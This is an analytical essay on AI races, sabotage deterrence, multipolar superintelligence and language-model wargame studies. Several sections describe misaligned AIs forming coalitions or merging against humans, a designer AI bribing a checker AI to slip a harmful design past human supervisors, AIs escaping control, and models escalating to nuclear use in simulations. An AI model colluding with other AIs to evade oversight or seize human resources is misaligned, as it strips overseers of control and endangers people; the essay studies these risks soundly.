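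Middle powers are in a poor position in all these scenarios. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make critical parts of the AI supply chain and could delay a superpower by withholding them, but by the paper's forecast, superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. These countries would then stop being essential, like the weak states in Niou and Ordeshook's growth model. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but their red lines would be unclear, and they would have no smaller steps to take before using those weapons.

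The remaining strategy is what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The patron must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a great-power war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If the patron has an even chance of being first and an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the wager has about a 26 per cent chance of success. If each of those three chances is 95 per cent, the chance of success is still only 43 per cent.

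The paper doesn't forecast in detail what would happen if progress stopped before AI could decide a war between superpowers. It does list risks from these weaker systems, such as new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, mass unemployment that concentrates power, and manipulative media aimed at individuals. Middle powers could also lose diplomatic influence if foreign AI companies automated much of their economies.

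### Agreeing on relative capability

A verified agreement would address unequal growth directly. If two states have 100 and 80 units of AI capability and each may grow by 10 per cent a year, the ratio between them stays the same. This goes further than resource stability, which permits unequal growth. The states could also agree to share computing power or models so that the weaker one catches up. The weaker state won't want a fixed ratio, because that would make its rival's lead permanent, and the stronger state won't want to share, because it would be giving its lead away.

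Hendrycks and colleagues consider a moratorium ineffective because states that sign one may not keep it. They also oppose one state trying to win a monopoly, because they think this would provoke the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees on the second point. It argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous, because the racing state could provoke a great-power war, lose control of its own system or see power at home become too concentrated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. That could remove the kind of human judgement that Petrov exercised in 1983.

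Whether states would keep an agreement depends heavily on how harmful they think a race would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest and identifies the harm from losing control as the key variable. In a simple game that illustrates this, the winner gains 50 units from dominance and the other state loses 50, while each state loses 100 if control is lost. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything.

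If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, a state that secretly races alone can expect to gain 35 units, so it has good reason to break the agreement. At 40 per cent it can expect to lose 10 units, so it does better to keep the agreement. The break-even point is one third. But even at 40 per cent, a state that knows its rival is racing does better to race too, because it then expects to lose 40 units instead of 70. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer restraint, but only if each believes the other is holding back.

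Verification can replace some of this trust. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, and a state caught breaking the agreement ends up in a race with a rival that has an even chance of winning. The state then expects to lose 10 units instead of gaining 35. Breaking the agreement is no longer worthwhile once inspectors have at least a 78 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. That threshold is higher when governments worry less about losing control.

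An agreement and a threat of sabotage can overlap. An agreement needs some penalty for violations, which could be sabotage, and MAIM needs inspections, which states would have to negotiate. The agreement is better for peace if it holds, but sabotage has the practical advantage that a state can threaten it without anybody's consent.

In "Racing Toward Clarity", a contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Perry World House produced with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. The title suggests one reason, which is that a short period of uncertainty gives states fewer occasions to attack out of fear. But it also gives them less time to set up inspections or correct a false alarm.

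### US–China talks in late 2026

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw two barely controlled AI races, one among companies and one between the United States and China. He found little sign of an arms-control agreement between the two countries (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Three months later, China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

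*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to superintelligence in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. The Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Both statements provided for another exchange in or before November. In the passages on AI, neither government accepted a limit on its AI capabilities, agreed to inspections or promised to refrain from sabotage.

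On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had established an AI dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement.

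The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead, which rules out most agreements on the distribution of capability for now.

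An incident channel could still make sabotage deterrence less dangerous. VOA recalls that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent broke into a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government might take it for the first step of an American attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation if China believed it, but a government that had ordered the sabotage would have good reason to send the same message.

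## Several superintelligent AIs: whose survival the balance protects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff between states that still control their AI systems. AI systems that pursued their own goals would themselves be actors in the balance. Several of them might check one another well enough that none became a singleton, but humans would not necessarily be safe among them.

### One superintelligence or several?

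In a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI could disable every later one (a unipolar outcome) or would have to live with rivals (a multipolar one). Their simplest model has two AIs, and the first attacks the second as soon as it can. The result depends on three lengths of time:

- attack time (*AT*), which the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack
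- defence time (*DT*), which the second AI needs to prepare a defence
- lag time (*LT*), by which the second AI's development trails the first's

The first AI wins if its attack takes less time than the second AI needs to catch up and prepare a defence (*AT* < *LT* + *DT*). Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 15 days behind. The second AI's defence is ready on day 18, before the attack finishes, so both AIs survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the first AI wins long before the second can respond. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each time vary a little around these averages, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second.

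They tentatively think that long lags and slow defences are both fairly likely. In cyberwarfare, attackers have the advantage until defenders have the resources to find nearly all their own weaknesses, because an attacker needs to find only one that the defender has missed. In one of their examples, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

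The odds change when there are more than two AIs and each can choose whether to attack. Suppose an AI values total victory at 100, living with its rivals at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if its chance of victory is above 60 per cent, so it would attack a single rival that it had a 90 per cent chance of beating. If it has five rivals and an independent 90 per cent chance against each, it beats them all only 59 per cent of the time, so it does better to leave them alone. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to spend its time on defence.

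Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs do not bargain. They defend this with Fearon's two reasons for war, arguing that AIs could hide their strength and that a leading AI could accept a concession and attack anyway. But their model does not include coalitions, and rivals that cannot trust the leader might still trust one another enough to combine against it.

### Coalitions against a leading AI

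Suppose every AI doubles its resources in six months, and the leader is three months ahead of two equal rivals. It has about 141 units to their 100 each, or 41 per cent of the total, so it can beat either rival but not both together. If resources double every month instead, the same lead gives it 800 units to their 100 each, and it is predominant. Two equal rivals can together hold back a leader that is up to one doubling time ahead, and four can hold back a leader that is up to two doubling times ahead.

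People who expect several AIs to coexist doubt that doublings will be fast enough for a lead of a few months to be decisive. A new model takes months to train, chips and power stations take longer to build, and each improvement may require more resources than the last.

A small lead could still grow if larger AIs grow faster. Empires and companies become harder to run as they expand, but copies of one AI might coordinate much more easily. The best reply is that the other AIs would see this coming. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a human player can usually turn a small early lead into an overwhelming one against computer opponents. This is much harder against other humans, who gang up on whoever is ahead, and long games often settle into two evenly matched alliances.

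Players in such a game can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, which makes balancing easier than it has been for governments. Qin's rivals saw the danger but could not hold a coalition together, and the countries ranked second to tenth in power have not combined against the United States. AIs may be much better at balancing than governments, but then they would also be better at combining against humans.

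### Would the AIs need humans?

The test for essential actors gives a rough answer. The numbers here are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the power of humans and future AIs on one scale.

Suppose three AIs hold 40, 35 and 20 units and all humans together hold 5. A winning coalition needs more than 50, half of the total. Any two AIs have at least 55, while humans and any one AI have at most 45. Humans are therefore in no minimal winning coalition, so Niou and Ordeshook's theorem does not guarantee their survival. The AIs can take the humans' 5 units without endangering one another, because even the strongest AI would have only 45 if it took them all.

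If three AIs hold 46, 30 and 19 units and humans hold 5, humans and the strongest AI have 51 together and can win. The other two AIs have 49 together and cannot beat the strongest without human help. Humans are therefore essential, and as coalition partners they count for exactly as much as the AI with 30 units, because either can give the strongest AI a majority and both are needed to defeat it.

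Humans hold 5 units in both cases, so their safety depends on how the AIs divide the rest. With three AIs, none holding more than half of all units, humans are essential only if the strongest has between 45 and 50. If humans have only 1 unit, the range narrows to between 49 and 50. By this test, humans are safest when one AI is close to predominance, which is also when the danger of a singleton is greatest.

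More AIs can help the humans, but only if the units are divided in the right way. If five AIs hold 29, 23, 18, 14 and 11 units, the AIs with 29 and 18 have 47 together and need the humans' 5 to win. If each of the five holds 19, any three can win without the humans, and two can't win even with the humans' 5.

The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* urges more attention to futures with many AIs. In a comment on it, a reader makes the hopeful case that humans might decide which of two warring superintelligences wins even if they could not defeat either one.

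Even then, humans in the model are guaranteed very little. In the second example, if the strongest AI and one of the others threaten them, humans can survive by ceding 4 of their 5 units to the strongest AI, which then holds exactly half of all resources. Humans keep only 1 per cent, and the strongest AI could absorb everyone if it grew even slightly faster than the rest.

### Bargains and mergers among AIs

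Wagner's finding that binding agreements can make a system of states less stable applies to AIs too. If the AIs with 46 and 30 units could make a promise neither could break, they could divide the humans' 5 units however they liked.

AIs might be able to go beyond promises and merge. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, Dai (2008) compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other knows. A merger removes some of these problems but creates new ones, because managers and employees have interests of their own. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to serve both their goals.

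*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes how such a merger might work. Each AI first learns to state its own values precisely. Together they then design a successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs, and give it all their resources. Humans cannot join because they don't know how to state their values in this form and could not check whether the successor had those values. The AIs could teach them, but each new member would reduce the others' share.

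In the first example, a merged AI might weight the three AIs' values 40 to 35 to 20. If each AI had been spending a fifth of its resources on defence against the others, the merger would free 19 units, almost four times what humans own. This would give the AIs a strong reason to merge even if they had no interest in human property. The result would be a singleton that its members chose. No AI would be eliminated against its will, but humans would face a single actor with 95 units.

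*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that in a world with 20 superintelligences and humanity, the 20 would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. It also rejects plans to have AIs police each other. Suppose that one AI designs a machine for humans and a second AI checks the design. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a harmful design through. A checker able to verify this commitment would have a reason to accept the offer, and the human supervisors would not understand what had happened.

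Nobody has built AIs that can do this, and it may be very difficult. A rival's neural network consists of billions of numbers, and each AI would have reason to disguise its own values or rig the successor, as *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* acknowledges. Companies would also try to hide their models from competitors. If AIs' ability to coordinate improves gradually, humans might see early attempts and respond.

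These difficulties make a merger less likely, but they also make a balance harder to sustain. AIs that cannot trust one another enough to merge may be unable to hold a coalition together against a leading AI. A balance would last only if the AIs cooperated enough to stop any one of them from becoming a singleton, without merging into a singleton themselves.

The AIs could also leave humans out without any exotic technology. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes a tribe whose land two hostile colonial powers both want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power cheat the other. The powers hate each other, but they have treaties and trade to discuss, and they meet far more often than either meets the tribe. They soon start bargaining over the tribe's offer too, until the other power proposes a better deal and the two divide the land. The same problem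 applies to the second numerical example, where a share of 5 units can be pivotal only if its owners can make and change deals as fast as everyone else.

### AIs that take the human side

The story assumes that no AI cares about humans. A critical comment titled *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* rejects this assumption. It argues that power-seeking AIs with random goals have nothing in common, whereas AIs that are even partly on humanity's side have an obvious shared goal to unite around.

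A single ally could make a large difference in the first example. If the AI with 20 units treats an attack on humans as an attack on itself, it and the humans form a bloc with 25 units. The other two AIs have 40 and 35, so any two of the three sides can win together. The bloc is therefore essential, even though humans alone are not.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome for a similar reason. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good future. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would share human values, which may be enough to bargain with. But if developers train all the AIs with similar methods, the same flaw could affect all of them. Having more AIs would then not improve the odds, because there would be a 10 per cent chance that many share human values and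 a 90 per cent chance that none do.

Friendly AIs might also fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AIs that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. Suppose two AIs start out equal. One grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other spends part of its income on people and grows by 15 per cent. After 20 years, the second AI's share of their combined total has fallen from a half to 30 per cent. Unlike unfriendly AIs, a friendly AI may also be unable to merge with any other. According to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that does not.

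### Resources that nobody can seize

In Niou and Ordeshook's models, a unit of resources is worth as much to whoever seizes it as to its owner. Human work is different because an AI cannot seize goods that people have not made yet.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the economics of predatory rulers to an AI that cares nothing for human welfare. If people can sanction theft, the AI may do better to trade with them. If it is too strong to sanction but has rivals, people can flee to whichever AI takes least. If one AI rules everywhere but is patient, it still gains from leaving people enough to stay productive. If it has no long-term interest in them, people can produce only what they need to live on, so it has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither sanction the AI nor escape it,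 and the AI is short-sighted.

Suppose people produce 5 units a year beyond what they need to live, but stop producing if an AI takes everything. To an AI that takes 2 units a year, and values each year's income at 80 per cent of the previous year's, this income is worth 10 units in total. Seizing everything once would bring it 5. The AI therefore has reason to leave people alive and working, even if no coalition needs them.

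This protection lasts only while the AI has no better use for the resources people live on. If it could remove the people and make 3 units a year from the same land and energy, it would value that at 15. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the point with an analogy from ecology. A predator cannot survive without its prey, but companies design AIs to do what people do, which makes AIs more like an invasive species that displaces a native one. Thompson's argument seems strongest while AIs are very powerful but still depend on human labour, and much weaker after that.

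The AIs' goals might also limit the danger. An AI that wanted a modest amount of something would have no use for the last 5 units. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that power-seeking agents with different goals usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. But that claim is about powerful agents, and humans with 5 units would not be powerful. Being ignored is also less safe for weak agents than for powerful ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to.

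### Who benefits if the AIs survive?

People value the survival of states largely because it protects the people who live in them. An AI's survival has value only if the AI protects somebody or its own existence matters morally, and coalition models have no bearing on the moral question. System stability protects humans too if they count as an actor. But if only the AIs count, the system can be stable even after humans have lost everything, much as the balance among Russia, Prussia and Austria survived the partitions of Poland.

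Resource stability would do more for humans, because it would let them keep what they have. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, if three AIs hold 50, 30 and 15 units and humans hold 5, nobody can take any of those 5. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who hopes that law could give humans similar protection. He compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Humans would have few skills to offer, but they could live well if the robots respected their property and used the same law with humans as among themselves. The post replies that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves.

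Peace among the AIs would spare humans from being caught in the fighting, but the AIs could make peace by dividing human property among themselves. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises this problem in response to *Gaming the Future*, a book which expresses the hope that many AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The AIs might check one another effectively and still act together as an unchecked government over humans.

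Avoiding a singleton is therefore a different aim from keeping humans in control, and either is possible without the other.

| | Humans in control | Humans not in control |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A democratic world government that directs its AIs | One AI that defeats its rivals, or several that merge |
| No singleton | Several states, each in command of its own AIs | Three AIs with 95 per cent of resources that check one another |

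"Humans in control" can also mean that very few humans are in control. If the three AIs with 40, 35 and 20 units obey their owners, humans hold all 100 units, but the owners command 95 of them and everyone else has 5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that states will demand AIs that serve their own interests rather than humanity's. *The Manhattan Trap* questions whether democratic checks could contain the people who controlled a superintelligence. A balance among the owners might protect each of them but leave everyone else as inessential as before.

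Some measures help with one aim and hurt the other. Better computer security makes it harder for a hostile AI to disable its rivals, but it also stops a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones. More AI projects would shorten the time between the first powerful AI and the second, which makes a balance more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs at all, or to find and disable them before they escape control. They are unsure whether more projects would make humanity safer overall, even though they think several superintelligences are probably safer than one.

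## Whether a balance with frequent conflict is acceptable when AI is involved

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligences would probably be safer than one, but this depends on how much the AIs would fight. In *The polarity problem*, they warn that AIs could get stuck in long wars that nobody wins. Humanity might then become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs shared human values.

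States that use AI may also have to choose between preserving a balance of power and keeping the peace. Someone who regards a singleton, or single world authority, as the worst or least reversible outcome may accept wars that prevent one, as European statesmen accepted wars against Napoleon. Those who think wars with advanced weapons could end civilisation will put peace first, even if that means accepting a singleton. Others hope to avoid both dangers through agreements that each side can verify.

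### Arguments for and against a singleton

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no outside world to limit the damage. When a single state goes bad, people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and their technology and example can spread to it.

Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of turning permanently tyrannical within a century. In a world of ten equal states, the expected share of people under tyranny is a tenth, the same as under a singleton. But if each state's risk is independent of the others', the chance that all ten become tyrannies is one in ten billion, while a singleton has a 10 per cent chance of leaving nobody free. The argument for a balance therefore works even if a singleton is no more likely to be tyrannical than an ordinary state. It is weaker if tyranny spreads from one state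 to another.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives reasons to expect a singleton to be worse than an ordinary state. Ruthless people would compete hardest to control it, and it might lock in one set of values for everyone. A single organisation would test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily. The post adds that rule by one power has historically coincided with totalitarianism and genocide. This history is weak evidence, since no government has ever ruled the whole world, and some of the worst genocides took place during wars between states.

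The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to. Bostrom's examples include arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war, and a race to colonise space that would use up its resources. Competition might also favour whatever spreads fastest over what people value. And if one group is likely to gain a decisive technological lead anyway, a singleton set up beforehand might share the benefits more fairly.

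Both sides can appeal to irreversibility. Earlier empires fell, but Bostrom thinks a future singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. Human extinction would also be permanent. A bad singleton is therefore not obviously worse than a war from which humanity never recovers, though it is worse than almost any other war.

Bostrom also thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. If he is right, wars may only postpone it, and what kind of singleton forms matters more than how long it is delayed. Delay could still help if people used the time to design better institutions, though frequent war makes that harder.

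### The arithmetic of repeated war

Suppose, purely for illustration, that actors fight one major war per decade on average, and that each war has a 2 per cent chance of being a catastrophe from which civilisation does not recover. If wars occur at random, the chance of getting through a century without such a catastrophe is exp(−10 × 0.02) = exp(−0.2), or about 82 per cent.

Wars can also create the dominant power they are supposed to prevent. If each war has a further 3 per cent chance of leaving one actor dominant, the chance that neither happens is exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, over a century, and only 8 per cent over 500 years.

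| Wars per century | Chance that a war is catastrophic | Chance that a war leaves one actor dominant | Century without catastrophe | Century without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 3% | 82% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3% | 95% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 37% | 27% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 82% | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 96% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 82% | 77% |

Wars might still be worth their risks if peace would probably lead to a singleton. If we generously assume that the wars in the first row stop every singleton that unequal growth would otherwise produce, the chance that the century ends in catastrophe is about 16 per cent, and the chance that a war leaves one actor dominant is about 24 per cent.

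If a singleton would be as bad as a catastrophe, the wars reduce the overall danger only if a peaceful century has more than a 39 per cent chance of producing a singleton. If a singleton would be half as bad, perhaps because it might turn out well, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. If it would be less than a fifth as bad, no probability is high enough to justify the wars. If a peaceful century has less than a 24 per cent chance of producing a singleton, the wars make one more likely, so they don't reduce the overall danger however bad a singleton would be.

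Nobody knows the right values for these inputs. Europe had 15 wars between great powers from 1700 to 1913, or about 0.7 a decade, but nuclear weapons have since changed how readily great powers fight. The chance that a war leaves one actor dominant is harder to estimate, since one system ended in conquest and the other did not. The chance of catastrophe is the least certain, because no war has yet destroyed civilisation and expert estimates of nuclear risk alone differ by a factor of more than 40.

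The risk of catastrophe may also rise from one war to the next. If improving weapons give the first of ten wars a 1 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the second 2 per cent, and so on up to 10 per cent for the tenth, civilisation has about a 57 per cent chance of surviving all ten. A defender of the balance could plausibly reply that a successful war like the last one against Napoleon makes the next few decades safer by weakening the strongest actor, but this does not apply to wars over a province.

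### How AI changes the risks

AI could make wars more frequent through both of Fearon's reasons for war. Governments find AI capabilities hard to measure, so rivals are more likely to misjudge each other's strength. These capabilities may also improve in sudden jumps, which would make it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises about the future.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that very capable AIs might not avoid wars that hurt them. Intelligent agents can end up in a conflict even when some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. He also argues that a conflict that harms humans may not harm the AIs. For example, an AI with copies of itself in many places might lose little in a war that destroyed several cities.

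An AI that tries to do what its overseers want could still get into conflicts they would not endorse, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). It may be bad at cooperating, or it may misunderstand the overseers' preferences that matter in a bargain. For instance, an AI might correctly learn that its government wants a disputed island, but not that the government would gladly give up the island to avoid a war.

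AI could also save lives in any given war by replacing soldiers with machines, but this could make war more tempting. In the earlier bargaining example, a war cost each side a tenth of the territory, and both preferred peace if state 1's share was between 0.4 and 0.6. If machines cut the cost to 0.02, that range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. If wars became three times as frequent while the chance of catastrophe in each fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the chance of a century without catastrophe would fall from 82 to 74 per cent.

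The prospect of war also puts pressure on governments to skip safety work. For example, a government with a six-month lead could spend those months testing a new AI, which would cut the chance of losing control of it from 10 to 4 per cent. If losing control would do the government 100 units of harm, the tests reduce its expected harm by 6 units. But if giving up the lead raises its chance of losing a war by 15 percentage points, and a defeat would do it 50 units of harm, the delay adds 7.5 units of expected harm, so the government skips the tests. It does not count the harm that losing control would do to the rest of the world.

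Estimates of the cumulative risk from repeated wars should include this danger. If each war, or the race before it, adds a 2 per cent chance that somebody permanently loses control of a powerful AI, the chance of a century without any of the three disasters falls from 61 to 50 per cent.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave when they play governments in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

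At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. After nuclear threats or strikes, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The result is still directly relevant to preventive war, because a state whose rival is about to become unstoppable also faces a deadline. Testing such a model only in a calm scenario could make it look much safer than it is.

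Three of the games ended in full nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident turned it into full nuclear war. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne included them in the totals for the models' behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the totals, but the accidents do not explain why the models made no concessions, and they are a real danger when both sides are already using nuclear weapons.

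Reports of the results also differ. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95 per cent figure for nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives that figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and again for games with tactical nuclear use.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a calmer result at first. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves, so they do not know which difference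 mattered.

Another explanation is the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while officials discuss their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from those doubts. Panda and Reddie add that these games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave.

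The largest of these tests makes the models look more cautious. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, with different countries in the leading role and the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent.

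These results differ from Payne's partly because they measure different things. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one strike. The rest of the difference may come from the pressure of a continuing contest, different models or how Payne set up the scenarios.

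The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap could reflect real differences in strategy. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

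*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American students who faced the same crises, including disputes over Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises went on, so escalation in a simulation is not unique to AI, though students may not choose as heads of government would.

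Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more often after a prompt that encouraged coercion, although escalation in the simulation included hostile rhetoric and economic pressure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins if it launches them. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

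Earlier studies gave similar warnings. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let language models lead invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated conflict between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national-security experts. A policy brief on the Rivera experiments from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also cites a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

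The 2 per cent in the arithmetic cannot come from these experiments, because no government lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep this decision. Bad advice from AI is the nearer danger. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use these systems to support decisions. A system that never suggests a concession could make a crisis worse even if a human makes the final choice, and one that gives different answers to the same question is hard to rely on. If governments shorten the time for human review to keep up with a rival's AI, this advice will have more influence on their decisions.

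### Sabotage and war between great powers

Whether frequent conflict is acceptable depends greatly on the kind of conflict. A cyberattack that delays an AI project may kill nobody, while a war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions. If occasional sabotage could keep any actor from becoming dominant, it would preserve a balance with much less harm than the wars of the eighteenth century did.

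The main danger is that sabotage leads to war. Suppose states sabotage one another's projects once a year. If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, they can expect one war per century. Given the chances of disaster in the first row of the table, they have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding both catastrophe and dominance for the century. If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, they can expect ten wars, and the chance of avoiding both falls back to 61 per cent.

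The risk of escalation therefore matters more than the number of attacks, and it is probably much higher for a missile strike on a data centre than for covert damage to software. Cyberattacks are also dangerous because the victim may not know who attacked it or whether more attacks are coming. An attack that damaged a laboratory's security might help a dangerous AI escape.

A balance that relies on occasional sabotage may be tolerable if states can keep the attacks limited. A balance that needs a great-power war every decade is much harder to defend, even for someone who fears a singleton above all. A single war to stop a permanent tyranny is different because its risks do not accumulate. But governments would have to recognise the tyranny in advance, and most have believed their own wars were necessary.

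### Verified agreements

An agreement to limit dangerous AI projects could reduce the risks of both catastrophe and dominance by one side. Suppose it cuts the number of wars from ten per century to one but gives one side a 10 per cent chance of cheating its way to dominance during the century. The chance of avoiding both outcomes is then about 86 per cent, compared with 61 per cent under frequent war. The agreement is still better unless the chance of successful cheating exceeds about 36 per cent.

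AI may help states make and monitor such agreements. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI representatives could find and negotiate acceptable terms with much less effort. It also describes programs that can read one another's code, so that each can check how the other will respond before committing. The post expresses hope that tools like these might support agreements between states, although none is ready for that.

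A strong enough agreement might become a singleton. Inspectors who could enter any data centre, backed by a force that no state could resist, would have much of the power that people fear in a singleton. An agreement that covered only AI would still fall short of Bostrom's definition, which includes control over matters such as taxation and territory. If an agreement did grow into a singleton, some of the dangers might be avoidable, since Bostrom thinks a good one could deliberately preserve a variety of societies. He also warns that forcing a singleton on powerful opponents can be harmful, as can trying to prevent one. An agreement that states can leave avoids some of the harm of each.

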